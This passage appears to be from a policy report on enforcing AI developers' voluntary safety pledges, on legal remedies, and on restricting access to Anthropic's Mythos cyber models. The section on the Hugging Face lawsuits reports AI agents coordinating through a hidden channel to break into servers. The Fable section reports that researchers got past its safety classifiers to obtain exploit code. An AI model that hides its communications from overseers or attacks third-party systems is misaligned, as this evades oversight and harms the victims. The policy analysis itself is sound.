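*Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that members of Responsible Care had reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than the chemical industry as a whole. Lenox says the researchers sampled 1,500 chemical companies and allowed for differences in plant size and products.

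| | White House commitments | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Wang and colleagues | King and Lenox |
| Companies studied | 16, all of them signatories | About 1,500, both members and non-members |
| What they measured | Published evidence on 30 indicators | Improvement in pollution control |
| Main result | Average score of 53%, ranging from 13% to 83% | Members improved more slowly than the industry as a whole |

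The chemical study provides much stronger evidence about conduct. American factories have had to report their toxic releases to the government since the late 1980s, so researchers could compare members' releases with those of non-members. Wang and colleagues had no comparable data and scored only companies that had signed, so their results cannot show whether the pledge changed anything. Members of Responsible Care would probably have scored well under their method, since they had adopted a long list of written practices.

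Wang and colleagues found that companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry association, scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the others. This gap may not contradict the chemical result, because membership itself helped companies pass tests on sharing information. The forum's six members at the time were also among the largest developers, with more staff to write reports.

King and Lenox worried that a shared code could act as a "smoke screen" that makes careless companies look careful. Companies with poor records would then have a reason to join, which may explain part of the gap between members and non-members. The comparison therefore does not prove that joining made anyone worse, but it does count against the idea that peer pressure and shared values will reliably improve behaviour without penalties. An earlier Australian study, *Policing Pollution* (1994), also found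 that Responsible Care suffered from collective-action problems, in which each company gains from the industry's good name whether or not it does its share.

The threat of regulation seems to encourage industries to write codes. Nash studied environmental codes at American trade associations and found that they appeared in industries that the public and government considered untrustworthy or unsafe. But the chemical industry faced that threat from the start, and members of Responsible Care still lagged. A weak legal duty may not achieve much either. California has required large AI developers to justify material changes to their frameworks since January 2026, yet Zhu found that a reader could not identify 67% of the changes in revisions after that date, compared with 60% before it. The sample is too small to show that the law made things worse, but it shows no improvement.

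Responsible Care later made compliance compulsory and introduced audits. The trade magazine Chemical Processing called this change "remarkable", but its praise is not evidence that pollution fell faster afterwards. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004), Lenox still treated free riding as a central problem and looked for public policies that could help self-regulation work.

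The American nuclear industry had a tougher arrangement. Its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, assessed power plants and could turn to the government regulator if an operator did not respond. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the regulator its findings, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Because the industry had both outside inspection and a regulator that could order shutdowns, the example cannot show which mattered more. An auditor hired under the White House Accord could inspect an AI developer but would have no such regulator to turn to, since CAISI cannot order a developer to withdraw a model.

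## What can make a voluntary promise enforceable

The White House Accord sets no penalty for ignoring it, but the law may still impose one. Depending on how a promise is worded, breaking it can be deception, breach of contract or evidence of carelessness. A few newer statutes also require developers to follow the policies they publish.

### False statements to customers

US consumer law rarely punishes a company just for breaking a promise to the public, but it does punish deception. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A developer that falsely says outside auditors check its controls is therefore at greater legal risk than one that said it hoped to hire auditors.

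The FTC has policed voluntary codes this way before. Until 2015, American companies could join Safe Harbor, a voluntary scheme for handling Europeans' personal data. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to belong or comply. It generally can't fine a company for a first deception, so these cases usually end in an order not to repeat it. Breaching an order can be very expensive, as when Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order.

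The FTC still pursues companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, according to Holland & Knight (2026), but it has cut back enforcement over the capabilities themselves. No FTC case over a frontier developer's safety pledge is publicly known.

States have been more aggressive. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally under the state's deceptive-practices law. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and contrasts it with a list of alleged harms to ChatGPT users. Florida is seeking more than $50,000 and a court order to stop the practices. OpenAI could answer that such a general statement is an aspiration nobody can prove false. It would be much easier to test a promise to hire an auditor by a specific date.

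### The Hugging Face lawsuits

Two lawsuits over the July break-in at Hugging Face will test how far older laws reach. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed one in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law and is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another law as unfair competition. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), LASST alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and some 700 joined the attack, in tests that OpenAI ran without the classifiers meant to stop high-risk cyber activity.

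A California law in effect since January 2026 bars OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. But LASST still has to show that OpenAI accessed the servers "knowingly", which may be difficult if nobody at the company told the agents to attack.

Hugging Face is not a party. LASST says it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST asks only for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from unauthorised access. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

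California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has broader powers. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued on 16 November, alleging that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. He wants money and a court order to stop the risky activities (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

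Bonta called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that he was singling the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That may be true, but it is a weak defence if the other laboratories were careless too.

The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial sum for a company that Florida's complaint values at over $850 billion. Misleading statements can cost far more, because courts may count each one separately. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over the company's marketing of pelvic mesh, largely because it had distributed so many misleading materials.

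A court order could matter more than the money. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor its tests, or OpenAI agreed to do so in a settlement, a later failure to monitor them could put the company in contempt of court. Both cases were still at an early stage in December.

### Claims made to investors

Federal securities law forbids false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling shares. Under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, the Securities and Exchange Commission can seek fines, and investors who lost money can sue for damages. They have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. The rule also covers private share sales, so it applies to unlisted developers as well as to listed companies such as Google, Meta and Nvidia.

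The closest precedent is a case against the coal company Massey Energy. After an explosion killed 29 miners at one of its mines in 2010, investors accused the company of misleading them about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million. Massey's statements were specific enough to compare with what happened in its mines. Courts have been much less receptive to lawsuits over general declarations about integrity and compliance, which they tend to treat as statements no sensible investor would rely on.

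Regulators have used these rules against exaggerated claims about AI. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for overstating how they used it. No comparable case over a frontier developer's safety pledge is publicly known. A developer that told investors it had passed an audit it never commissioned would be an obvious target for one. But only investors and the authorities could act, so someone harmed by the model would get no compensation under these rules.

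### Contracts

A promise in a contract binds the company to the other party. CAISI's testing agreements could contain such promises, but outsiders can't tell whether CAISI could demand anything under them if a developer withheld a model. CAISI's only practical remedy may be to end the cooperation, which would hurt the government as much as the developer.

The government has more power as a buyer. If an agency made an annual outside audit a condition of buying a model, it could withhold payment or cancel the contract if the developer skipped one. A developer that falsely certified that it had been audited could also be sued under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and lets an employee sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle such a suit by a former employee, who accused it of misrepresenting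 its compliance with cybersecurity rules.

States can do this too. In spring 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a certification scheme for the state's AI vendors. Ropes & Gray sees it as an example of how a standard adopted for one purpose can set expectations across a market. A bank or hospital could put the same condition in its own contract with a developer, though few customers would have the bargaining power to insist.

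### Negligence

People who sue a company for carelessness have to prove that it owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable company and caused their injury. A voluntary pledge can help show what that standard is. If the leading developers have all agreed that outside audits are sensible, a developer that skips one will have trouble arguing that reasonable companies don't do them. Ropes & Gray warn that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become "de facto standards of care". Those standards could also apply to companies that never signed the accord, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

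An industry can't protect itself from liability by promising very little. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that the whole industry might have lagged behind what ordinary care required.

Causation would be hard to prove. A hospital that lost its records to an AI-assisted attack would have to show that the missing audit would have found the weakness and that the developer would then have fixed it. Negligence law also applies only after someone has suffered harm, and it often doesn't compensate purely financial losses. No court is publicly known to have treated a frontier AI pledge as the standard of care.

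### Laws that require companies to follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended to resemble SB 53, imposes similar requirements. The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties, and developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they are meeting them.

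| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ computing operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes "systemic risk" |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
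| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Code published in July 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

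SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. But a company can loosen its framework if it publishes the change with a justification within 30 days.

Even a legal duty to keep a promise can be unenforceable if the promise is vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. But as the drafter, it was also the first to interpret that wording, and it answered that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods.

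SB 53's incident rules have gaps too. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face break-in reportedly caused none of these. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' hidden channel might qualify. Bonta's suit, as Barmann describes it, relies on nuisance and unfair competition claims instead.

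A very capable model could also fall below a threshold based on computing power as developers learn to do more with the same amount.

The European rules have the strongest penalties. For a company with $100 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $3 billion, and the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Enterprise DNA, an AI training company, notes that enforcement for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time for a major case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does.

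### Federal bills and the attack on state laws

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one. On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would impose duties that increase with the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors want uniform standards instead of differing state rules.

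That bill would legally require the audits that companies only promise under the accord. But in exchange, companies might no longer have to follow the stricter parts of state law. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

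Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered the Senate bill the most likely route to action that year but found the two sides divided over how far to go. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the state ones, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. His complaint about cost has some merit, though SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are similar enough that a company could probably satisfy most of both with one framework.

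Congress had passed none of these bills by mid-November. In December 2025, Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

### Government pressure and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also punish a company without claiming it broke a promise. They can stop buying its products, investigate it or restrict its exports, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June. Customers, employees and the press can apply pressure, but they can't keep a product off the market.

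The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest example of this leverage. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can bar a company's products from defence work. Congress created such powers mainly to keep compromised equipment out of sensitive systems.

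Courts have ruled differently on the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law from the Pentagon's, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

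That reasoning complicates the case for letting developers keep control of their models. Such control can protect the public, but a military customer may see it as a threat to its operations. The appeals ruling gives the government a way to punish a company for insisting on safety limits.

Government pressure can therefore be stronger than any of the penalties in American AI law, but officials can use it against safeguards as easily as for them. Dario Amodei signed the accord at the White House four days after the appeals ruling. There is no evidence that the two events were connected, but a company in that position would find it hard to refuse to sign.

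### If a signatory skipped its audit

Suppose one of the six signatories, a publicly traded company with customers in California and Europe, has not hired an outside auditor by the end of December 2026. Whether its promise could be enforced would depend largely on whether it admitted this.

| Route | If the company says openly that it has no auditor | If it claims an audit that never happened |
|---|---|---|
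| Consumer protection | A weak case, unless the company never meant to keep the promise | The FTC could seek an order; California could also seek penalties for each misleading statement |
| Securities law | Little to sue over once investors know | Investors could sue if the truth came out and the shares fell; regulators could seek fines |
| Contract | A remedy only for customers whose contracts require the audit | The same, plus triple damages if it falsely certified the audit to a federal agency |
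| Negligence | Nothing until someone suffers harm that an audit would have prevented | The same, though the false claim would look bad in court |
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million if its published framework promises the audit; otherwise probably nothing | A possible further violation, for a false statement about risk or compliance |
| EU rules | No duty to follow the accord, but the Commission could ask how it meets the AI Act | Fines if it gave the Commission false information |
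| Informal pressure | A complaint from the White House task force, and possibly lost contracts | The same, with greater embarrassment |

New York could add little before the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January. After that, its law would raise the same question as SB 53 about what the company's framework promises.

A company could thus skip the audit and face almost no legal risk if it was honest about doing so and had left the audit out of its framework and contracts. Lying about the audit would carry much more risk, but someone would have to expose the lie. Since the audits can stay private, the evidence would most likely come from an employee. SB 53 protects some staff who report violations or serious dangers to the attorney general, and the False Claims Act offers whistleblowers a reward if federal money is involved.

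The easiest fix would be for each signatory to add the audit promise to its published framework. In California, the promise would then have legal force until the company changed the text, and the company would have to publicly explain the change.

### Would enforcement stop companies from signing?

The main argument against enforcing pledges is that companies would stop making them. Deception law already punishes a developer that promises an audit and lies about it, while a competitor that promised nothing faces no such liability. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell a developer to promise less, or to write "aim to" instead of "will". Meta's choices fit this argument. It signed the unenforceable accord but refused to sign the European Code, which regulators use to judge compliance with binding law.

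OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code despite the risk of large fines, and xAI accepted the chapter that matters most for safety. They presumably found it easier to follow an agreed method than to persuade the Commission that their own was good enough. Companies will sign a demanding code if they have to meet the underlying legal duty either way.

The case for leaving pledges unenforced would be stronger if unenforced pledges had a better record in the chemical industry and among AI developers. An enforceable pledge may be more valuable than one that more companies sign because they can break it without consequences.

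Penalties should distinguish between a broken promise and a wrong forecast. A developer that tries a new safeguard and finds that it doesn't work should be able to report this without being fined, or it will have a reason to keep quiet. But whether a developer hired an auditor is a matter of fact and within its control. Congress or a state could require an audit of every large developer, so that no company could avoid one by refusing to sign, and leave the technical methods to the companies' own standards.

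## Limiting who may use a powerful model

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can choose who uses the model as well as which safeguards apply. Most restrictions on users take one of five forms, and developers often combine them.

| Restriction | What it stops | What it costs legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the model | Misuse by any customer, though not theft of the weights or misuse by staff | Nobody outside the company can use it, even for defence |
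| Admitting named partners | Use by strangers, unless they steal a partner's account | Organisations left off the list have to wait, while their competitors may not |
| Checking identity | Anonymous use, and easy return by people the developer has banned | Paperwork, delay and less privacy; some honest applicants can't qualify |
| Blocking certain requests | Harmful requests that the filters recognise | The filters block some harmless work too |
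| Excluding people by nationality or place | Open use by the excluded group, but not misuse by a criminal at home | Law-abiding foreigners lose access, including the developer's own staff |

Anthropic's Mythos models were subject to each of the five restrictions at some point between April and October 2026. Anthropic chose four of the restrictions, and the US government imposed the limit on nationality.

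### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

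Anthropic offered Claude Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source programs. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare.

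On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) noted. Many of them run power, water, healthcare or communications systems, or maintain software that such organisations depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic would not name the organisations.

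### Fable 5 and its filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners the same day. Fable's extra safeguards are classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or for attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags either, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this affected under 5% of sessions.

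The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. With this margin, a trick that gets slightly past the filter is likely to unlock only low-risk work. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model, and scientists bore much of the burden because most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus. Anthropic later narrowed the biology filter. It defended the broad first version by saying that waiting for a better one would have delayed Fable by weeks or months.

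Business customers also lost some privacy. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect attacks spread across many requests.

Before the launch, outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. But Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial, and Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually.

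### Eighteen days under export control

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and it made no exception for Anthropic's employees. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American users and the Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 to defend their systems.

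The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration believed Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

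Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier releases. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws from Amazon's report. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could also find the flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. These tests support Anthropic's view of this jailbreak, but they don't show that the next one would be equally harmless, and officials had to decide without knowing whether it would be.

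On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reproduces their 12 questions. Among other things, they asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Commerce had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order, and what would persuade the department to restore access.

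Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The list had more than 100 American institutions on it, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable stayed blocked. Mythos was the more dangerous model, but officials knew who would be using it, whereas anybody could have tried Amazon's technique on Fable.

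On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also interrupted ordinary coding and debugging more often, and this disruption continued after the controls were lifted.

In return, Anthropic had to promise to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

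### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

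The second ground fits the order poorly because Commerce restricted every foreign person, including Canadians and Germans. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these provisions so broadly (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

A more basic doubt is whether someone who types a question and reads the answer has received an export. Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only if the technology is released to that person. A Fable user never sees the weights or the source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export, and companies have relied on that advice since. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think it has none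 now.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might reply. Commerce's best argument is probably distillation, since a foreign laboratory that collects enough of the model's answers can reproduce some of its abilities without seeing the weights. But the regulations already exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the rule on deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The essay concludes that the legal basis was "novel and uncertain".

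Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Lutnick lifted it a week later, so a ruling was no longer urgent. Commerce has not given up the legal theory, so it could send another developer the same kind of letter.

### Where access stands now

Fable is back on general sale. In October, Anthropic listed the model's successor, Fable 5.1, as generally available, with filters that still block most cyber work.

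Anthropic has widened access to Mythos much further than its April announcement suggested. Security professionals apply for models with fewer blocks through the company's Cyber Verification Program, which it reorganised into three tiers on 6 October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) extended all three tiers to Mythos. The table shows the rules in early December, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page.

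| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
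| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, with delays | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Eight months after Anthropic limited the first version of Mythos to about 50 organisations, an independent bug hunter with a paid subscription can apply for the current version, Mythos 5.2. Individuals must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must confirm their legal identity and attest to security measures such as multi-factor authentication.

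Red Team applicants must also run background checks and show that they do this work. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, and evidence of a recent job. These are sensible requirements for checking a business's history, but they would exclude a talented newcomer, and a criminal group could probably buy a small firm that already met them.

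Members of Project Glasswing move to the Specialized tier without reapplying. On 30 November, Anthropic also made Mythos 5.2 available to verified defenders in the US public sector through a section of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work, as it announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

Since August some customers have been able to benefit from Mythos without using it directly. Claude Security, a scanning product, runs Mythos on a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer can't ask the model for an attack, because the product offers no way to prompt it. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that this carries much less risk than direct access, which seems right. But defenders get only the outputs the product was built to provide,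 so they can't use the scan to test whether a suspected flaw is exploitable.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red.

Applicants describe their organisation and the defensive work they want to do. According to its guide to the scheme, OpenAI considers identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell access or build it into a product for customers. A large contract doesn't guarantee access to the most specialised models.

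Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the person signing in is the account's owner. Without the key, someone who stole a password would gain the trusted user's privileges. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that individuals must pass a government ID check. OpenAI turns down anyone under 18 and doesn't offer the scheme in every region.

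OpenAI's stronger model is harder to get than Anthropic's. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. Even Red members need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model.

Identity checks can exclude legitimate users and admit people who intend misuse. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed some Blue members, who had to reapply with no guarantee of getting back in. It also acknowledges on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the checks will not prevent all misuse. A person with a real passport and a real job in security could pass every check while intending to misuse the model. The checks do give investigators a name, which may deter some people who would have misused an anonymous account.

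### Who gets left out

Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, and the criteria it published in October would exclude most Chinese applicants. In an earlier version of the same help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, the company said that it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A Chinese hospital or bank could be refused because of the laws it operates under, even if it is defending itself against the same criminals as an American one.

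Friendly countries got much more access at first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access to Mythos. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of the countries in the June expansion, including Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

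Ten days after that expansion, the order cut off Mythos 5 everywhere. The first exemptions, on 26 June, went to American organisations, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating over its foreign partners. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to do this a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for European AI. Their complaint is hard to dismiss, because a power company in an allied country that builds its defences around an American model can lose access to it overnight over a dispute in which the company has no part.

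AI developers have a similar power over security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that these firms now compete on access to models as well as on talent, data and infrastructure. A firm that Anthropic or OpenAI turns down may lose customers to one they accept. Both schemes now have published criteria, which reduce this danger, but Anthropic and OpenAI still make most of the decisions themselves.

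### Whether early access gives defenders a lead

The main justification for giving defenders access first is that they can fix their software before attackers get a comparable model. In August, Anthropic said Project Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time" to do so.

A head start helps only if the partners find the flaws that attackers would later have found, and repair them before attackers have a model that can find them. Users then have to install the repairs. The restrictions must also hold in the meantime, because a stolen account or a universal jailbreak would end the lead early. If partners find flaws much faster than maintainers can fix them, they build up a list of unrepaired weaknesses that would be very valuable to a thief.

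The best published figure covers only the first of these steps. By early June, the original partners, about 50 of them, had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. To fix the vulnerabilities already found within that period, maintainers would have had to patch roughly 830 to 1,670 a month, while partners went on finding more. Anthropic said that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to confirming, disclosing and patching them, but did not report in its June announcement how many of the 10,000 had been fixed.

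The window may also have been shorter than Anthropic forecast. OpenAI released the "Mythos-like" GPT-5.6 about five weeks after that forecast. GPT-5.6 had safeguards, so its release didn't give attackers an equivalent of Mythos. But Anthropic noted in its defence of Fable that the models able to find the flaws in Amazon's report included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot AI. If that is typical of simpler flaws, defenders had no head start on attackers in finding them, and early access to Mythos can have helped only with flaws that weaker models miss.

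There is still a good case for the head start. Maintainers had patched the OpenBSD flaw and two of Anthropic's other prominent examples before Anthropic described them in April, so attackers could no longer use these flaws against anyone who had installed the updates. Anthropic also chose many partners that supply software to others, and when one of them repairs a widely used program, organisations without access to Mythos also benefit. Early access has probably made some important software safer, but the published evidence can't show that defenders as a whole moved ahead of attackers. A convincing test would compare the partners' software with similar software that nobody had scanned with Mythos, and count how often attackers later broke into each.

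### A licence by another name

Critics on the right and the left had already described the government's pre-release reviews as licensing in disguise. The Mythos episode gives them stronger evidence, because Commerce required a licence. Lutnick then decided which organisations could use Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Axios called the arrangement part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime".

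Several facts support the opposite view. The order applied to one company and lasted 18 days, and Commerce lifted it once Anthropic had dealt with the reported jailbreak. Developers have since released stronger models with no published licence requirement. Anthropic alone decides on most applications for Mythos, and the government takes part only in reviews for the top tier. Mayer Brown also offers a narrow reading of the order, as a response to the offensive abilities of two particular models rather than a claim of authority over AI models in general.

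On balance, the critics are right about June but overstate what followed. For those 18 days Anthropic needed permission to offer two of its products to foreigners, and in practice to anyone. Since then it has needed no licence, but Commerce can restore the requirement if it decides Anthropic has broken its promises. That gives officials much of the leverage of a licensing system without its usual protections, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

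Anthropic's complaint was about the process. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent law grounded in technical facts. When it got Fable back, it asked for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to every frontier developer. Such a licensing law would restrict Anthropic more often than the June order did, but the company would know the rules before it launched a model.

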